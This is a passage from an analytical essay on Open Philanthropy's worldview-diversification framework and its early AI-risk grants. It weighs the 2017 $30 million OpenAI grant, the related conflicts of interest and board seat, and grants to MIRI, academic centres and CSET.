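He did not recommend any of this to small donors, even those giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

### What the rule meant for AI

Worldview diversification justified spending a large amount on AI, but much less than the whole budget. Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year, over the next decade or so, could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause like this, help the field grow and attract other funders. He thought that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. The $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 was large by this standard.

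Staff had no formula for setting the amounts. Where they could, they roughly compared grants with cash transfers to poor people. Otherwise, they asked whether a grant would substantially strengthen the people and organisations working on the cause. They would fund "reasonably strong" opportunities in especially promising or neglected causes, but looked for "very strong" ones elsewhere. Karnofsky considered AI both especially promising and neglected, so AI grants probably faced the lower bar. This approach made sense while Open Philanthropy had enough money for every grant that qualified, but it didn't provide a way to decide what to cut if money ran short.

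### The separate pots of money

*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed a more systematic approach, in which Open Philanthropy would divide its capital into "buckets", each based on a different worldview. It would judge grants from a long-termist bucket by how much they improved civilisation's long-run prospects, and grants from two near-termist buckets by their benefits over a shorter period. One near-termist bucket would count only benefits to humans, and the other would give significant weight to animals.

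Karnofsky had come to doubt that a common unit was possible. Suppose a funder is unsure whether a chicken is worth at least 1% of a human or nothing. If the unit is one improved human life, a 10% chance that chickens count makes each worth at least 0.1% of a human, which is enough to justify giving a great deal of money to chickens. If the unit is one improved chicken life, a human is worth either fewer than 100 units or an astronomical number of them. With a 10% chance of the astronomical number, the funder would give practically everything to humans. The funder's beliefs are the same in both cases. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but knew no clear principle for choosing it.

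Karnofsky also thought that a funder should take a rare chance to do enormous good by one worldview, even if that meant doing somewhat less good by another. In his example, chicken campaigns do the equivalent of five human life-years of good per dollar, while ordinary human charities do one per $500. A newly found treatment for a rare disease would improve two million life-years for $1 million, or two per dollar. That is 1,000 times better than the usual human charity but less than half as good as the chicken campaigns. Karnofsky would fund the treatment, although a funder using a single ranking would reject it.

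Open Philanthropy considered several ways to set the size of each bucket:

- by credence, roughly the probability that one would endorse the worldview after long reflection
- by the value at stake, so that a worldview with a 20% credence might get extra money if its opportunities would be 1,000 times as good
- by deals between worldviews, such as more money for the long-termist bucket if the risk of civilisation's collapse rises above an agreed level
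- by practical needs, such as keeping good scientific advisers or learning from quick results

Karnofsky had not settled on a way to combine them, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision, but he named some likely shares. Long-termist causes would get at least 50% of all available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which for the near future would probably mean following GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell's top charities received $75 million for 2017. Policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for about five years. Farm animal welfare would keep at least its current commitment.

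AI had no share of its own and would compete for long-termist money with biosecurity, work for international peace and other causes. But the forecast of transformative AI helped to enlarge the long-termist bucket, because Karnofsky argued that if the forecast was right, this was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future. Dividing the money into buckets also meant that Open Philanthropy no longer judged all giving against a single benchmark. An AI grant now had to be a better use of money than the last long-termist dollar Open Philanthropy would otherwise spend, rather than look competitive with malaria nets.

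The 50% was a share of money that Open Philanthropy might take decades to spend, so it did not require large AI grants at once. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* describes an earlier plan to study how much to expand near-termist budgets and how much to reserve for later long-termist work.

Karnofsky's views had also changed more than the shares suggest. He now saw a substantial chance, "easily over 10%", that he would come to consider preventing extinction at least a trillion times more valuable than a simple count of lives saved today would imply. Ten per cent of a trillion is 100 billion, so the worldviews no longer had similar expected value by any ordinary calculation. The case for near-termist giving now rested mainly on the claim that such a calculation should not decide the matter.

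### Objections to the buckets

Fixed shares can waste money by every worldview's own standard. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) infers a funder's relative values from its spending. Suppose a funder pays $100 for a human life-year and turns down a hen life-year at $1, which makes a human year worth at least 100 hen-years. The next year it pays $5 for a hen life-year and turns down a human one at $50, which makes a human year worth at most 10 hen-years. Moving $100 from people to hens in the first year and $50 from hens to people in the second would have gained 90 hen-years without losing any human ones. Karnofsky's proposed deals could in principle capture such gains, but someone would have to compare the buckets regularly to find them.

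*EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* (Chappell, 2024) also disputes the choice of worldviews. Chappell, a philosopher, supported diversification but thought the usual three worldviews justified it poorly. They are divided mainly by whether to discount animals because of their species and whether to care only about people alive now, and he did not find either question especially uncertain. He thought the human-only near-termist worldview had particularly weak foundations. People fund global health partly because it is close to common sense, but a consistent concern for the near term might put vast numbers of shrimp ahead of poor people.

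Chappell proposed sorting causes into pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in humanity's capacities, and high-impact long shots. Animal welfare, global health and the reduction of existential risk would all still be included, but for different reasons. The case for AI grants would then depend mostly on how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value. This describes the disagreement over Karnofsky's 2016 forecast better than differing concern for future generations does. Many people who care about future generations doubted the forecast, and someone who cares only about people alive today could still worry about a catastrophe within 20 years.

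The proposal works less well for global health. One commenter objected that a funder who wanted to build human capacity would favour people with the best prospects of contributing, and might abandon the very poorest. Chappell answered that saving lives in poor countries is so much cheaper that it could still be the better choice. That may be true, but it makes the case for aid depend on what the poor will later produce, which is not why most people give.

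### Values that cannot be compared

In 2021 Open Philanthropy replaced the label "near-termist" with "Global Health and Wellbeing" and described that team as giving more weight to evidence and track record. In 2023 it renamed its longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", partly because it did not regard AI as only a long-term issue.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement, names four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and Animal-Inclusive. These partly meet Chappell's complaint, since they differ in their evidence and theories of change as well as in whose welfare counts. Karnofsky began with expected value, but Coefficient Giving now begins with the argument it considers strongest, that some moral views can't be compared on a common scale, and puts diminishing returns second.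 Because of the first argument, it generally divides money by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard.

A commenter in the forum thread *post on maximizing ev by diversifying w declining marginal* complained that the 2016 essay ran these two justifications together, although one requires causes to be comparable and the other requires them not to be. This is a little unfair to Karnofsky, who presented the agreement between people with different values as nearly the opposite of his first argument. But the commenter also found it "a bit fishy" to declare the causes incomparable and then divide money by the likelihood that each is best, and the current statement still has this problem. Credibility is a reasonable basis for dividing money, but the argument doesn't show why a worldview that seems twice as credible should get twice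 as much.

In practice, Open Philanthropy has continued to compare global health with catastrophic risks. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), explained why staff had reconsidered how to split money between them. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had eliminated a large funder of catastrophic-risk work. This more than halved the money that staff expected the field to receive, which by their usual assumption more than doubled the value of the next dollar spent there. Rapid progress in AI also led Berger to expect more transformative outcomes. Staff decided to try to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years and to cut donations to GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year.

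AI spending has since far exceeded the tens of millions a year that Karnofsky had in mind. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger 2026) reports that total giving passed $1 billion in 2025, and *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026) puts it on track for $2 billion in 2026. On these figures, AI's share would rise from about a third in 2025 to about half in 2026, though some of the commitments cover several years. Karnofsky's estimate of diminishing returns may still have been right for the small field of 2016, which had few organisations able to spend more. In 2018 he expected long-termist causes together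 to receive at least half of the money, and AI alone may now receive that much.

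## The OpenAI grant and the other AI grants, 2016 to 2019

Three-quarters of the money that Open Philanthropy recommended for AI risk in 2017 went to OpenAI. In March of that year, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, little more than a year old, that mainly did research to advance the state of the art in AI. Karnofsky joined its board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance.

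OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal, under which OpenAI could spend the money on its general work and Open Philanthropy would have a say in how OpenAI was run.

### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but it justified the grant mainly by the partnership. It wanted close relationships with the few organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. Staff thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Staff expected such labs to affect whether safety researchers could work effectively, how respectable safety research looked to other scientists, and what policymakers would hear if transformative AI seemed close.

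Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He intended to argue for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research, and to help connect OpenAI with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

Staff based the size of the grant on the forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If it came that early, they thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. They also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, and thought a close relationship with a leading lab would be useful in more situations than any single line of research. OpenAI also had other large donors, so it would depend less on Open Philanthropy than most of the field did.

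Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had disagreed about strategy. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks but might also increase them, because labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI later moved towards that view in its publications, and by March 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no clear disagreement, though they expected some to appear.

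Open Philanthropy correctly predicted that OpenAI would be important, and few people would have predicted it so confidently in 2017. But a more important lab can do more harm as well as more good, and in its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether $30 million might bring dangerous AI closer.

### The personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

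These ties affected the evidence for the grant as well as its appearance. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading candidates, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Staff did consult other AI labs and safety organisations. But the safeguard Karnofsky had described in 2016, telling the decision-maker about any connections, does little when a decision-maker has the connections. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that he and Cari Tuna approved the grants that investigators recommended. Open Philanthropy did not name the OpenAI grant's investigator or describe a different procedure for approving it.

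None of this shows the decision was wrong. Anyone who knew the field well enough to judge OpenAI in 2017 probably knew people who worked there, and the disclosure was unusually frank.

### Hoffman's objection

A month after the announcement, Hoffman's blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argued that the problem was the board seat's low price. The $30 million grant was only 3% of the about $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. Hoffman reasoned that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, and thought this was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a safety project.

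One reader replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that nobody seemed to be citing the grant as proof of its commitment to safety. Hoffman worried more about people who would come to the subject a year later, see the main funder of AI safety backing both OpenAI and the groups best placed to criticise it, hear no criticism, and conclude that everyone agreed.

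Another reader pointed out that having $1 billion in pledges was not the same as having the money. Hoffman answered that this made things worse, since Open Philanthropy would then be substantially expanding an organisation he believed increased the risk.

The reader was right about the pledges. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* puts Musk's contribution in OpenAI's first years at $38 million and describes him as its main funder. Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly four-fifths as large, much more than a token payment.

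Hoffman's point about endorsement still holds after this correction, because Open Philanthropy itself treated the size of a grant as a signal. It had limited a 2016 grant to MIRI to $500,000 partly because a larger one might suggest a stronger endorsement than it intended. The OpenAI grant was 60 times as large. Staff explained at length why they valued the partnership, but fewer people would read that explanation than would hear that a safety funder had given a lab $30 million.

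### Whether the money sped up AI

After OpenAI became one of the world's leading AI companies, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum said the grant had helped start a race. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money had paid for the grant, defended it in replies that are anonymous on the forum but listed under his name on a mirror of the site.

Moskovitz thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without Open Philanthropy. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he thought that OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised funds and set up its for-profit company earlier than it did in 2019, or that the original donors might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down, and was quite sceptical that it had sped them up.

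He also denied that OpenAI had sold the seat out of need. Start-ups often offer board seats to major early backers. He recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, was happy for Open Philanthropy to join but unconcerned if it declined.

OpenAI already existed in 2017, so Moskovitz was right that the grant did not create it. His claim about speed is harder to accept in full. He suggested that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on its donors' pledges, but Musk left the board in February 2018, after what journalists described as a failed takeover attempt, when most of the grant had yet to be paid. A lab short of money may also have to abandon expensive experiments. On the other hand, commercial investors might have replaced the $30 million with a larger sum and pushed harder for products. The grant could therefore have sped up OpenAI's research while delaying its move into commercial work.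 Either effect was probably small compared with that of the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky accepted that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare, but he did not consider the grant one of Open Philanthropy's worse ones. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He added that the grant had given Open Philanthropy a role in OpenAI's early decisions, so it had to be judged separately from the company.

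That is a fair distinction, but it means the grant's defenders need to show what Karnofsky did with his part.

### What the board seat achieved

Open Philanthropy had planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far Open Philanthropy agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks. A renewal would be justified only if OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk, or if Karnofsky's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

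Staff completed an internal review of the whole AI portfolio in 2017. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky wrote only that a public summary might follow. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published that summary or the three-year review of the OpenAI grant.

The best public description of Karnofsky's work on the board is one sentence by Moskovitz, who wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to think about them. Moskovitz was unsure what more he could legally share, and noted that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. His account is plausible, but it is very thin evidence for a $30 million decision, especially since he was the donor.

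Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021. Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, and found that OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from its website between October and November of that year. There was no announcement, and the exact date is unknown. He left because of a conflict of interest, as Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found the rival company Anthropic with her brother.

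*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, reports that Amodei and his co-founders left to start Anthropic after fundamentally disagreeing with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei also objected to Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal. So Amodei, who as an adviser had helped Open Philanthropy understand the field, came to distrust the leaders whom Open Philanthropy had called "highly value-aligned" in 2017. Karnofsky also lost his board seat as a result of the dispute, because of the family tie that Open Philanthropy had disclosed at the start.

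Helen Toner, who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board on 8 September 2021. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her as his successor. A commenter replied that the agreement over the seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but had no power to appoint her. In November 2023 she was one of the four directors who removed Altman, who soon returned. There is little basis for crediting or blaming the 2017 grant for his removal, since Altman had sat on the board throughout and three of the four directors who removed him had no known connection to the grant.

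Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought some of the board's history into court in 2026. In Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Toner said the board was used to not being informed. Her testimony mostly concerns the years after Karnofsky left, so it does not show that he was also uninformed, but it does show that a board seat can carry little influence if the company's managers control what directors know. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but this did not settle how much influence Karnofsky had.

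Christiano, the other adviser in the 2017 disclosure, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said joining was not an endorsement, and asked outsiders to judge AI companies by behaviour and results they could verify. By that standard, Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI remains unproven, since nobody has identified a decision that OpenAI made differently because Karnofsky was there.

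### The rest of the portfolio

Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million for AI risk in 2016 and about $40 million in 2017. Without the OpenAI grant, the 2017 figure would have been about $10 million, close to the 2016 total. The table compares the main grants with the kinds of work in Karnofsky's funding plans from May 2016.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Relation to the 2016 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
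| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.56 million | Technical research at an academic centre |
| 2016 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million | Technical research at an academic centre |
| 2016 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | About $2 million | Ready-made grant; strategy and policy |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Ready-made grant |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | Strategy |
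| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | A departure |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | Larger renewal |
| 2017 | Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford | About $2.75 million together | Academic technical research |
| 2018 | First AI Fellows | About $1.1 million | Pipeline building |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years | Further support |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years | Policy, on a much larger scale than before |

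The OpenAI grant fits the plans only under their last heading, which covered any other promising opportunities. The plans did not propose general support for a lab in return for a role in governing it. In 2016, Karnofsky was not sure that staff would find any very large opportunities that year.

Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, explained the strategy behind most of the other grants in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He asked his audience to imagine two worlds. In one, transformative AI arrives as a surprise and hardly anyone has worked on it as a career. In the other, good researchers and policy experts have worked on the problem for years and criticised one another's ideas. He thought the second world had a much better chance of a good outcome, so Open Philanthropy would try to build those research and policy fields.

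Nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future, but Dewey could measure the field's growth by counting researchers and seeing which grants brought in more of them. A field can grow without solving its problems, though. He said the worst case was that the field grew and alignment turned out to be easy, which would still be "pretty good". He was too optimistic, because it would be worse if the field trained people who went on to make AI more powerful without making it safer.

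### Technical research in universities

Dewey was fairly confident about how to build a field of alignment research, because machine learning departments already had people with the right skills. But students need professors to supervise them, professors need interested students, and both need workshops where they can present the work, so Open Philanthropy tried to supply all three at once.

The largest academic grant in 2016 helped Stuart Russell and several other professors start the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The Montreal grant supported Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. Both grants were meant to create more places in universities for technical safety research. Dewey spent a lot of time talking to the researchers before and after such grants because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain in a call for proposals.

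He prioritized inferring what people want and coping with unfamiliar situations, two of the problems Karnofsky had named in 2016. He added that a system unsure of its users' aims should act cautiously when the stakes are high. Researchers disagreed about how hard these problems were. Some expected to solve them in the ordinary course of making AI useful, others saw many problems that nobody knew how to approach, and most were in between.

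Until 2017 Open Philanthropy mainly supported students through their professors. Dewey expected much of the best work to come from PhD students who had started thinking about the risks early, so he planned a fellowship that would fund them directly. Open Philanthropy chose the first seven AI Fellows in 2018 and eight more in 2019. The fellowship was also his answer to the worry that training people takes too long. A PhD student already has most of the necessary skills, so redirecting one to work on the risks is among the quickest ways to get another expert.

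### The doubts about MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite what staff called strong reservations. They were not convinced that its approach was better than other kinds of safety research, and they had trouble judging the technical quality of its results. But they thought MIRI was thoughtful about AI risk and shared their values, and it had worked on the subject for longer than almost anyone.

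In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, covering about half its budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* attributes the change largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by both the field at large and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Staff had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. They were also less worried about signalling too strong an endorsement, because by then they had made several other AI grants.

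Staff did not say how many people they had asked, and one enthusiast is weak evidence if they had asked many. Given the opinions of most of their advisers, they were still sceptical that the research was valuable. They concluded only that it had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from everyone else's. That can be enough for a funder committed to hits-based giving. The grant is a clearer example of this approach than the OpenAI grant, since staff openly doubted the value of the research they were funding. In 2019, while the grant was still running, they added $2,652,500 over two years.

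### Strategy and policy

Dewey was least sure of himself on policy. He feared that governments or companies that saw transformative AI coming might race to build it, fight over it, or use it against most people's interests. He wanted specialists who could advise them, but such specialists would need to understand machine learning, international politics and the history of technology, and no academic department taught all three. He admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field".

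The early grants were small and scattered, and the largest went to the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts* (2017) records a $32,000 grant to a group that worked on strategic questions. Staff also talked to think tanks, companies and government bodies.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises US policymakers on technology and national security. That was more than it had recommended for all AI work in 2016 and 2017 combined, although at $11 million a year it was only slightly larger than the OpenAI grant on an annual basis. Karnofsky had planned for this category of grant, but the commitment was much larger than the experiments Dewey had described, and the centre's work on security extended well beyond transformative AI. Toner became one of its directors.

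In his report on 2016, Karnofsky wrote that AI as a cause had a very long time horizon and that he could not yet point to any tangible impact. In his reports on 2017 and 2018, he saw "hints of impact" only in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. The report on 2018, which Milan_Griffes (2019) summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed evaluating past grants as a major priority for the coming year.
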